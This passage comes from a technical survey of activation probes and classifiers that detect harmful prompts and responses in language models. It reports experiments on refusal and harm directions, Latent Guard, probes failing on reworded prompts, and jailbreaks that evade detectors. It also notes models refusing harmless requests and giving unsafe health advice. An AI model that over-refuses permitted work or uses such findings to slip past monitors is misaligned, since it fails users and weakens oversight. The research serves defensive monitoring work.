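| Meaning of a harmful response | explicit or detailed content in four categories | harmful text that complies with a malicious intent |
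| Harmful responses that followed a benign prompt | 32 of 141 | about 35–60 of about 1,500 |

A perfect detector of malicious prompts would therefore miss 23% of the harmful responses in the Microsoft sample but only 2–4% in the other sample. Much of this difference comes from the definitions and the choice of prompts, so neither figure is an estimate for a real service.

The Microsoft recall of 0.773, for example, depends heavily on two thirds of the prompts being harmful. If only one prompt in a hundred were harmful, and the models still responded harmfully to 12.8% of harmful prompts and 8.1% of safe ones, reviewing responses only after harmful prompts would catch less than 2% of the harmful responses. The 8.1% is almost certainly too high for ordinary traffic, since the annotators wrote safe prompts such as the one about the thumbscrew for a test of harmful content. If the rate for safe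 prompts were 0.3%, as in the invented service in the previous section, the policy would catch about 30%.

A third study, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), examines real conversations but does not label the prompts. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to score the responses for safety from 1 to 7, and gave each conversation the score of its worst response. In each country, 21–26% of the health conversations scored 3 or lower, which the study counts as high-risk. For questions about symptoms or about managing a condition, the share was 33–48%. The failures included unsafe doses, missing warnings and not sending the user to a doctor.

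Few people who ask about their symptoms have a malicious purpose, so most of these cases are probably harmful responses to benign prompts. Such harm looks common under this wider definition, and a filter for malicious requests would catch hardly any of it. But the volunteers are not a representative sample, and scoring each conversation by its worst response raises the rate. The scores also come from a model judging responses, the task at which GPT-5 did badly in the Microsoft study. As a partial check, one researcher read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific failure in every one, though a clinician might have disagreed about how serious the failures were.

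Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also had the judge rescore each response using a profile of the user from earlier conversations. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe then counted as unsafe for that user. For example, advice to fast is low-risk for most healthy adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. If the user mentioned the ulcer only in an earlier conversation that the model was not given, no probe could detect the harm, because neither the text of the exchange nor the model's activations contain the fact that makes the advice harmful.

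None of these studies tests a probe. Outsiders could not easily test one on the Microsoft exchanges, because the company has not released the full data and the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 are not public. Even with access, they would have only 32 harmful responses to safe prompts. If a probe caught 26 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 65% to 91%. The collection by Mishra and colleagues is public and comes from open models, so researchers could rerun the exchanges and record the activations. Its roughly 20,700 safe responses to malicious prompts would thoroughly test whether an output-side probe raises false alarms just because the prompt was malicious. Researchers need another source of harmful responses to benign prompts, such as models deliberately trained to misbehave broadly.

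## What activations encode before the reply

An input-side probe might detect that a request is harmful or that the model is about to refuse. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so the two usually occur together, and a probe can score well on prompt harm by detecting either. The difference matters for predicting response harm, because refusals are usually safe and a probe that detects upcoming refusals would mostly flag exchanges that end safely.

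### Two read positions

Chat models receive the user's message inside a template of marker tokens. A few of these tokens follow the message to end the user's turn and open the model's, and they are the same for every prompt. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template. Both can carry information about the whole request. The model also computes the first token of its reply from the last template token, so if it is going to open with a refusal, the final-layer activations at that token must reflect the refusal.

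Zhao and colleagues studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, which are open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the mean activation over harmful requests that it refused and the mean over harmless requests that it answered. These two groups differ in both harm and refusal, so a difference between their means could reflect either. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues also took harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused, and measured which mean their activations were closer to. Llama 3, for example, refused "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless question about trading.

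| Read position | Harmful request, model answers | Harmless request, model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Last instruction token | closer to harmful, refused | closer to harmless, answered |
| Last template token | closer to harmless, answered | closer to harmful, refused |

The prompts' activations clustered mostly by whether the request was harmful at the last instruction token, and mostly by whether the model refused at the last template token. This held in all three models, although in Llama 2 the clustering by refusal appeared only in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tried nearby tokens, but only the last instruction token grouped both the harmful requests that the model accepted and the harmless requests that it refused by harmfulness in every model.

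The way Zhao and colleagues found harmful requests that the models would answer weakens the evidence for the instruction token. They also ran the requests without the closing template tokens, which cut Llama 3's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 96% to 59%. When Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar repeated this procedure on 18 models, the models mostly replaced the missing refusals with incoherent text rather than help. For Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful prompts counted as answered grew from 39 to 226, but the share that the model had really answered fell from 88% to 10%. The model would probably refuse many of these prompts in normal use, so their resemblance to other refused prompts is unsurprising.

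### Steering and the reply-inversion test

Grouping shows only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the activations and observed the effect on the reply. This technique, called steering, adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. They used two vectors:

v_harm = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless), at the last instruction token

v_refuse = mean(refused) − mean(answered), at the last template token

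Adding either vector made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, in up to 94% of cases with v_harm and 100% with v_refuse. On the other two models, v_harm produced far fewer refusals. The two vectors were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). But since both could produce refusals, this experiment could not establish that v_harm affects the model's judgment of the request rather than just its tendency to refuse.

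The reply-inversion test separates the two effects by making "No" mean that the request is harmless. After a request such as how to kill the lights in a room, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A vector that only promotes refusal-like replies should leave the "No" in place, while one that makes the request seem harmful should change it to "Certainly".

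In Qwen2, adding v_harm increasingly changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding v_refuse generally left it at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting v_harm made the model answer "No", but subtracting v_refuse did not. Llama 3 gave consistent results with a differently worded question.

The two interventions differed in location as well as direction. Zhao and colleagues added v_harm only to the tokens before the question, but added v_refuse to all the input tokens, including the template, because v_refuse had little effect otherwise. The test is good evidence that the vectors do different things, but somewhat weaker evidence that v_harm represents a general concept of harm.

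A further experiment suggests that there are several harm directions rather than one. The vector for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the vectors for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal vectors. Subtracting this harm vector changed Qwen2's answer to "No" on all the test requests about hate, harassment and violence. Subtracting the vector for political campaigning changed the answer on only 32% of them, and subtracting the average harm vector over all categories changed it on 52%.

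The read position also matters in other models. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) separated harmful from harmless requests with a linear rule in 12 models, including some whose ability to refuse had been edited out. However, the harm direction obtained by taking the maximum over the words of the request was 73° away from the one at the last template token. An angle of 90° would mean the two were unrelated. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that activations at the template token where four models select a reply vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 at content tokens in three of the models. Activations at the template token may therefore hold less detail about the request.

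### The Latent Guard detector

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It reads the last instruction token and asks, at every layer, whether the activation points more towards the mean of the harmful examples or the mean of the harmless ones. The score is the average difference:

Δ(x) = (1/L) Σ_ℓ [cos(h_ℓ, μ_ℓ⁺) − cos(h_ℓ, μ_ℓ⁻)]

Here L is the number of layers, h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, and μ_ℓ⁺ and μ_ℓ⁻ are the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Latent Guard flags a prompt if Δ is above zero. In a toy model with three layers, a prompt might have cosines of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.71 with the harmful means and 0.55, 0.50 and 0.60 with the harmless ones. The differences are 0.07, −0.02 and 0.11, so Δ is about 0.05 and the detector flags the prompt. The method has no weights to train and needs only the two means at each layer,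 which Zhao and colleagues computed from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

Such a detector might catch a harmful request even when the model complies. Zhao and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Latent Guard caught 42–75% of successful jailbreaks that wrapped a harmful request in a persuasive argument, depending on the model, while Llama Guard 3 caught 0–18%. It also passed 79–100% of the harmless prompts that the models had refused, compared with 50–84% for Llama Guard 3. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, the models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores hardly changed.

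Latent Guard did worse than Llama Guard 3 on some tests. With Qwen2, it caught 54% of jailbreaks based on ready-made templates, while Llama Guard 3 caught 91%. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions caught fewer unsafe messages than Llama Guard 3 and raised more false alarms. Each detector also used its own threshold, so one could have caught more jailbreaks partly because it flagged more prompts of every kind.

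Wording can change the harmfulness signal even when the intent stays the same. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, answered 340 of the indirect versions but only 12 of the blunt ones. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary benign prompts, Latent Guard caught 66% of the indirect requests that the model refused and 24% of those it answered. Among the 284 requests that the model refused when direct but answered when indirect, the indirect wording lowered the harmfulness signal by an average of 2.4 times its standard deviation on the benign prompts.

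This could mean that the harmfulness signal depends on the model's decision whether to answer. Alternatively, softer wording might make a request look less harmful to any reader and, separately, make the model more willing to answer it. Comparing refused with answered requests in a single model cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Judgment and plan

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar distinguish them by treating a detector's score for prompt x in model m as a mixture:

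s_m(x) = a·J_m(x) + b·P_m(x) + error

J, the judgment, measures how harmful the request looks from its topic, wording and context. P, the plan, rises with the probability that the model will refuse. The weights of J and P in the score are a and b. If b is large, a jailbreak that makes the model less likely to refuse also lowers the score, and a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses gets a high score. The score is then a poor independent check on the model, even if it detects harm well on ordinary prompts.

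Developers cannot simply estimate a and b from the scores, because the model's plan depends on many of the same features that make a request look harmful. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar instead use prompts where two models, A and B, disagree about whether to refuse. A score that measures only a judgment both models share cannot predict both models' refusals on these prompts, because A refuses exactly when B answers.

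The table covers four prompts, two that only model A refuses and two that only model B refuses. It gives a score that both models share, then two scores that partly follow each model's own decisions.

| Prompt | Model that refuses | Shared score | A's own score | B's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

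For each model, take the AUROC of its score for its own refusals, which is the chance that a prompt it refuses scores above one it answers. With the shared score, A's refused prompts win three of the four comparisons, so its AUROC is 0.75. B's win the remaining one, which gives 0.25. With the separate scores, each model's refused prompts win three of four, so both AUROCs are 0.75. The disagreement statistic adds the two AUROCs and subtracts 1:

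Π = AUROC_A + AUROC_B − 1

Π is 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 = 0 for the shared score and 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 for the separate ones. Any score that is the same function of the prompt in both models gets exactly 0, even if it is a bad measure of harm. Π is 1 if each score perfectly tracks its own model's refusals.

The models disagree often enough for the test. Each pair differed on between 115 and 317 of 1,048 prompts. Models can disagree even when their training data is the same. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave small models the same data and safety training but different random seeds during pretraining. The rates at which two such models failed to refuse each jailbreak had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.98 for two copies of one pretrained model given separate safety training.

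A score can still reflect a model's plan when Π is near 0. If all the models would refuse the same prompts for the same reasons, Π cannot distinguish that shared part of their plans from a shared judgment. For comparison, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar also computed Π for a direct measure of a model's plan, the probability that its reply opens with a typical refusal word, and got 0.45 on the same prompts.

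### What the two positions carry

The study covered 15 open models from four developers, with up to 32 billion parameters. The disagreement medians exclude two of these models because their refusal labels were mostly wrong on the relevant prompts. The original Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.04 at the last instruction token, while the same formula gave 0.23 at the last template token.

A second test supports the same conclusion. It measured how well the score predicts this model's refusal after controlling for whether the request is harmful and how many other models refuse it. An increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds of refusal by only 1.15 at the instruction token, compared with about 4.9 at the template token. Softer wording, which affects every model, can therefore explain most of the link between the instruction-token signal and refusal. Some of the link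 remains, especially on harmless requests that particular models wrongly refuse.

Both kinds of error occurred on one harmless prompt, a request for four synonyms for "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay's opening paragraph. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the instruction token, apparently because of the violent word. Gemma-3-12B mistakenly refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the template token, in line with that refusal.

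What a detector measures depends on the layer and the amount of labelled data as well as the token position. At the template token, activations in the early layers were about as independent of the refusal decision as those at the instruction token, and the connection to refusal appeared about 40–50% of the way through the model. With enough labelled examples, a probe at the template token can also learn harm instead of refusal, but it then detects fewer harmful prompts, as the next results show.

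### Detection on reworded prompts

On new prompts similar to the training data, every activation-based detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998. These prompts were too easy to show which detector was better, so Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar compared the detectors on 2,248 reworded prompts that superficially suggested the wrong label. The harmful prompts used slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak wrappers. The harmless ones used similar wrappers or alarming words, as in the request about synonyms.

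The study tested 38 readers, its term for combinations of a scoring method, a read position and a training set. It also used each model's own refusals as a detector. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful reworded prompts and 4.5% of the benign ones. For a fair comparison, the researchers set every other detector's threshold so that it flagged as many benign prompts as the model refused.

| Detector | AUROC for prompt harm | Harmful prompts caught |
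|---|---|---|
| Model's own refusal | — | 32.1% |
| Original Latent Guard, last instruction token | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe, last instruction token | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| Original Latent Guard, last template token | 0.78 | 43.9% |

Figures that depend on the model are medians over the 15 models. The word-frequency classifier counts words and pairs of words, gives more weight to those that appear in few texts, and applies a linear rule. It uses no language model, yet it ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard did at the instruction token in all 15 models. It was trained on 2,000 examples of each class, compared with 100 for Latent Guard, but training Latent Guard on the larger set raised its median AUROC only to 0.65.

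Latent Guard's weak result is partly due to its simple averaging. A linear probe at the same position, with the same 4,000 examples, reached 0.81, about as good as a classifier on sentence embeddings. The probe was clearly better only on harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher. Otherwise, the activations at the end of the instruction offered little that an ordinary text classifier could not obtain. Jev, a commercial classifier that scores the text against a written definition of harm, did better, with an AUROC of 0.90, and caught 67% of the harmful prompts.

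Moving Latent Guard to the template token raised the share it caught to 44%, compared with 32% for the model's own refusal. When each model is compared with itself, the median gain was smaller, at 7 percentage points. Twelve of the 15 models showed a clear gain, and none showed a clear loss.

Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, a model with the median rates refuses about 320. The template-token detector flags about 300 of those and about 120 of the 680 that the model apparently answers. The detector catches more harmful prompts than refusal does only because of those 120, but many of the replies to them may be refusals that the study missed, since it counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In a check of 135 replies to harmful prompts that lacked such a phrase, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different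 words. However, the check did not specifically select replies that the detector had flagged, and a few of the flagged replies that the researchers read complied outright.

Two more results suggest that the detector mostly measures the plan. Detectors built to measure refusal caught about as many harmful prompts, 40–45%. When the researchers trained linear probes at the template token on more harm labels, the gain over refusal shrank from 8 percentage points with 100 examples per class to 3 with 500, then became a loss of 2.5 with 2,000. The disagreement statistic fell from 0.25 to 0.12 over the same range, so the probes became more independent of refusal as they got worse at catching harmful prompts.

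The same division appeared across all 38 readers. Those with Π of 0.18 or less did not clearly beat the model's own refusal on the full test set, with median gains of at most 3 points, while those with Π of 0.25 or more gained 4 to 10 points. No reader was both independent of the refusal decision and clearly better than it on the mixed set. The researchers tested only class means, linear probes and small neural networks at two positions, so a detector that combines information from the whole prompt might do better.

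### When the request is benign

Both signals concern the request or the intention to refuse it. When the parent asks for a two-year-old's paracetamol dose, the request is not harmful and the model has no evident reason to refuse, so neither signal should be high, whatever dose the model then gives.

This is an inference from what the signals measure. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested their detectors against labels for whether the response was harmful. They used labels for the request and for whether the model refused. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar checked replies only to assess the refusal labels.

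A benign request can still trigger either signal, as the request about synonyms did. The Microsoft prompt about the thumbscrew might also receive a higher harmfulness score because it mentions a torture device, but the detector would then be detecting a risky topic rather than the harmful response.

Among harmful requests, the template-token signal may be stronger when the model is about to refuse than when it is willing to answer, which is the more dangerous case. In the example of 1,000 prompts, the model refuses about 300 of the 420 that the detector flags. Those flags correctly detect prompt harm but are false alarms for response harm.

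The inference applies only to these two signals. A forecasting probe trained on labels for the model's actual responses might still use other information in the prompt's activations to pick out some risky benign questions.

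## Tests of probes on user inputs

In most tests of input-side probes, researchers label prompts as malicious or benign and measure how often the probe's classifications match those labels, without considering the model's answers. Many probes score above 98%, but scores can fall sharply on prompts from a source that was not in the training data.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the final-layer activation at the last token of the prompt. Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same collections.

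Wang and colleagues then trained new probes on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three other collections. Accuracy was 79–95% on Dolly, which also contains ordinary instructions, but 0–43% on the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench. They describe the drops in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points, although most of the drops on Dolly were smaller than 15 points.

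Each new collection was entirely benign or entirely harmful, so low accuracy on the harmful ones could mean that the threshold was too high. The share of each collection that the probes flagged shows that the threshold was not the only problem.

| Model and harmful training set | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
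| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. One possible reason is that the probes respond to sentence form. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions, so a probe could separate them without detecting harm. Such a probe would miss the harmful requests in AdvBench, which are also instructions.

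### Phrasing and trigger words

To test whether probes relied on phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63–92% of these harmless versions. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts to remove the original phrasing, and the probes flagged only 0–17% of the reworded prompts.

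Since neither version was harmful, the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. The study did not report results for rewording the harmful originals in the same way, which would have shown whether the probes could still detect harm without the familiar phrasing.

The probes also reacted to individual words. They flagged 40–80% of the safe questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

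A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases separated harmful from harmless prompts in the familiar datasets with 84–100% accuracy. Llorente-Saguer found that every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does, so a classifier that checked only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified 96.5–100% of each collection correctly. The probes failed to extract the information behind these answers, and using a different layer or type of classifier did not solve the problem.

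Other studies found that probes generalize better. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation, trained linear classifiers on AdvBench and Alpaca, and tested them on harmful requests from two new collections. The average AUROC over 12 models was 0.96–0.98. These results may differ from those of Wang and colleagues partly because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The new requests may also have been more like the training prompts.

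Simple cues such as alarming words are less useful to a classifier when the same words appear in both safe and unsafe training prompts, as they do in XSTest. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes on XSTest and tested them on types of XSTest prompt left out of training. The probes had an AUROC of 0.88–0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes reached only 0.67–0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. The probes also flagged 29–42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

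*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested a similar remedy on prompt injections. A standard probe flagged a median of 80% of harmless conversations matched to the attacks. A probe whose training data also included matched harmless examples flagged 17% and still caught nearly all plain-text attacks. Both probes had an AUROC near 1.00 on the usual evaluation, so it could not detect this difference.

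### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this problem across 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary messages. Fomin trained a probe on all datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. Standard cross-validation, by contrast, puts prompts from every dataset in both training and test data.

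| Model | AUROC, standard cross-validation | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can predict the label by recognising the dataset. A classifier trained on Llama's activations identified the dataset 89% of the time. However, Fomin does not claim such shortcuts cause the whole gap. Removing the features identified as shortcuts barely changed the AUROC, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

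The AUROC may also be lower partly because Fomin pooled scores from separately trained probes, which may use different scales. A harmful prompt scored by one probe could then rank below a benign prompt scored by another, even if each probe ranks its own prompts well.

Results varied widely between datasets. At the default threshold, the Llama probes caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench when those datasets were left out of training. They caught 99% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The Llama probe flagged 17% of ordinary emails from Enron.

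At a stricter threshold, the Llama probes and Llama Guard had similar false-alarm rates (3.7% and 3.0%). The probes caught more jailbreaks than Llama Guard (60% vs. 29%) but fewer direct harmful requests (65% vs. 97%).

### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Models can often recognise harmful requests when asked, so a probe might work better if the model were already classifying the prompt. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to start its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the end of this instruction. The system then discards the instruction and answers the original message, so the extra text adds little computation and does not affect the answer.

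They tested the method on 13 benchmarks, again leaving out one dataset at a time. For comparison, they tried other instructions of similar length, including one to classify the input as "A" or "B" with no meaning attached to the letters. The table gives averages over the nine datasets that contain malicious prompts. Each cell shows the AUROC, then recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Model | No instruction | Classify as A or B | Classify as malicious or benign |
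|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90, 31% | 0.93, 22% | 0.94, 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94, 30% | 0.95, 34% | 0.95, 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92, 18% | 0.94, 35% | 0.95, 42% |

On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels improved the AUROC almost as much as the real ones did. Telling the model only to read the message carefully changed the AUROC by less than 0.01. So asking for a classification seems to help the probes rank prompts, even when the labels do not name harm. Naming the real categories mattered more for recall at a low false-alarm rate, especially on Llama, but the probes still missed about half or more of the malicious prompts. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects true harmfulness.

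### The long-prompt problem in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using about 3,200 mostly short examples. Because users can send Gemini up to about a million tokens, the researchers also tested the probes on long prompts in which a short attack request came before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

Averaging the scores over so many tokens dilutes the attack. An attention probe should do better because it gives some tokens more weight:

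f = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small neural network has transformed it. The learned vector v scores each token for harm, and q determines the token's weight. Suppose a prompt has ten harmful tokens, each with about 3,000 times the weight of a harmless one. Together they get 97% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 3% in a prompt of 900,000, so the probe may miss the attack in the longer prompt.

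The MultiMax probe replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ(vₕ·yⱼ)

Each head h has its own scoring vector vₕ and keeps only its highest-scoring token. The probe then adds the results from all the heads. Extra harmless tokens can no longer dilute the harmful ones, but each extra token increases the chance of a false alarm.

Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a compromise, the rolling attention probe, for further tests. It computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result.

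| Detector | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 15.3% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 9.4% | 2.38% |
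| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% | 2.04% |

The weighted error combines nine error rates and gives ordinary false alarms ten times the weight of missed attacks, so it is not the share of prompts a detector gets wrong. Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Other attacks remained difficult to detect. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively.

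The evidence that the rolling attention probe beats older designs is fairly strong. The researchers trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. When they simulated repeating this procedure, the rolling attention probe beat the linear probes every time and the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. Its ranking relative to Gemini is less certain because the error bars are wide.

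### Passing uncertain prompts to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Gemini in a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as benign if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Gemini classifies only the prompts with scores between the two.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when the cascade sent fewer than a tenth of the prompts to Flash. The two classifiers can do better together because they make different mistakes. But most of the confidence intervals for different versions of the cascade overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

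This work informed the cyber-misuse probes that Google deployed in Gemini for users. The published error rates come from the test sets, not the deployed service.

### From prompts to answers

Kramár and colleagues studied probes only on inputs and left probes on model outputs to future work. They did not test whether a monitor could flag an answer partway through. Anthropic's probe also processes the answer.

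The error rates on prompts are weak evidence of how well the probes detect harmful responses. If Gemini refused every short attack in the test set, the rolling attention probe would still flag 91% of them, and every flag would be a false alarm for a harmful response.

The attacks rewritten as stories are a partial exception, because an automated grader checked that the model's answers to them were harmful. The probe's 42% miss rate therefore applies to harmful answers to malicious prompts. But the set had no safe answers for comparison and no benign prompts, so the results can't show whether the probe's output depends on what the model writes.

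None of these studies tested whether a probe trained on requests can detect harmful answers when run on the answer tokens. Wang and colleagues' results give little reason to expect this to work, since their probes relied on the phrasing of requests, which answers rarely share.

A probe that did not rely on phrasing might do better, but a high score on prompts would still not show that it can detect harmful answers.

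## Probes that read the response as it is generated

A probe that scores the answer token by token can flag a wrong paracetamol dose as soon as the model writes it, so the system can stop the answer there. Training such a probe is difficult because the label usually describes a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token, including those in a harmless opening. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's solution and a trial on real traffic. The paper builds on a 2025 study of monitors that read only prompts.

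### A precursor that read only prompts

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), compared detectors that use little compute to flag requests for help with biological weapons. They scored only the prompt, partly because prompts contain most of the tokens a service processes. They trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 from red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it.

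| Monitor | How it works | Extra computation | Detects about as well as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | averages the activations over the prompt | 0.1% | less than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | scores each token, keeps the highest moving average | 0.1% | a separate classifier costing 2–9% |
| Suffix probe | adds a question about harm, reads the last token | 3% | a separate classifier costing 2–9% |
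| Retrained last layer | trains a copy of the model's final layer to classify | 4% | a separate classifier costing 25% |

The costs are shares of the main model's own computation. They are partly illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its architectures confidential.

The mean probe and the moving-average probe were trained the same way and differed only in how they scored new prompts. Scoring tokens separately kept a dangerous passage from being diluted in a long text. But training used one average vector per prompt, so the researchers did not have to decide which tokens counted as harmful.

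The moving-average probe also worked well as a first filter. When it passed only suspicious prompts to the most compute-intensive classifier, the computation required fell more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. However, the red-teamers had been attacking other classifiers and didn't know about the probes, so the study does not show how well the probes would work against people trying to evade them.

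### One label for many tokens

Suppose two answers to the parent's question open with the same advice about fluids and rest, but the first then gives the right dose and the second gives the adult dose. The training set labels the first answer safe (0) and the second harmful (1). The simplest way to train a live probe is to copy each answer's label to all of its tokens. The activations on the shared opening are identical, so the same vectors appear once with each label, and the loss is lowest when the probe gives them a score of 0.5.

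That score is a reasonable forecast, since half of the answers that start this way turn out to be harmful, but it is wrong as a description of the text so far. A system that cut answers off at 0.5 would stop both answers before either had mentioned a dose.

When a probe monitors a response as it is generated, a single false alarm is enough to cut off a safe answer. A safe answer of 300 tokens gives the probe 300 chances to raise one. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the system would cut off about 3% of these answers.

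In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of copying labels on a detector, a small neural network that reads activations from Qwen3-8B. With copied labels, the detector raised 137 false alarms on the test set and missed 10 harmful answers. They then retrained it, adjusting the targets after each pass through the training data. They took the point where the detector's score rose in a harmful answer as the likely start of the harm, and lowered the targets for the tokens before it. False alarms fell to 38 and misses rose to 31, and F1 improved from 0.88 to 0.94. When only the score on the final token counted, F1 was 0.93 with copied labels and 0.94 with the new targets, so most of the errors caused by copying came from scores in the middle of answers.

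### The weighted loss

Anthropic's method keeps the exchange-level label but changes how much each token counts in training. The probe is linear and reads the activations from every layer of the model, joined into one vector. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, the vector has 188,416 numbers. Running the probe still takes about 1/21,000 as much computation as running a guard model with four billion parameters.

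In training, the probe's logits are averaged over the last 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

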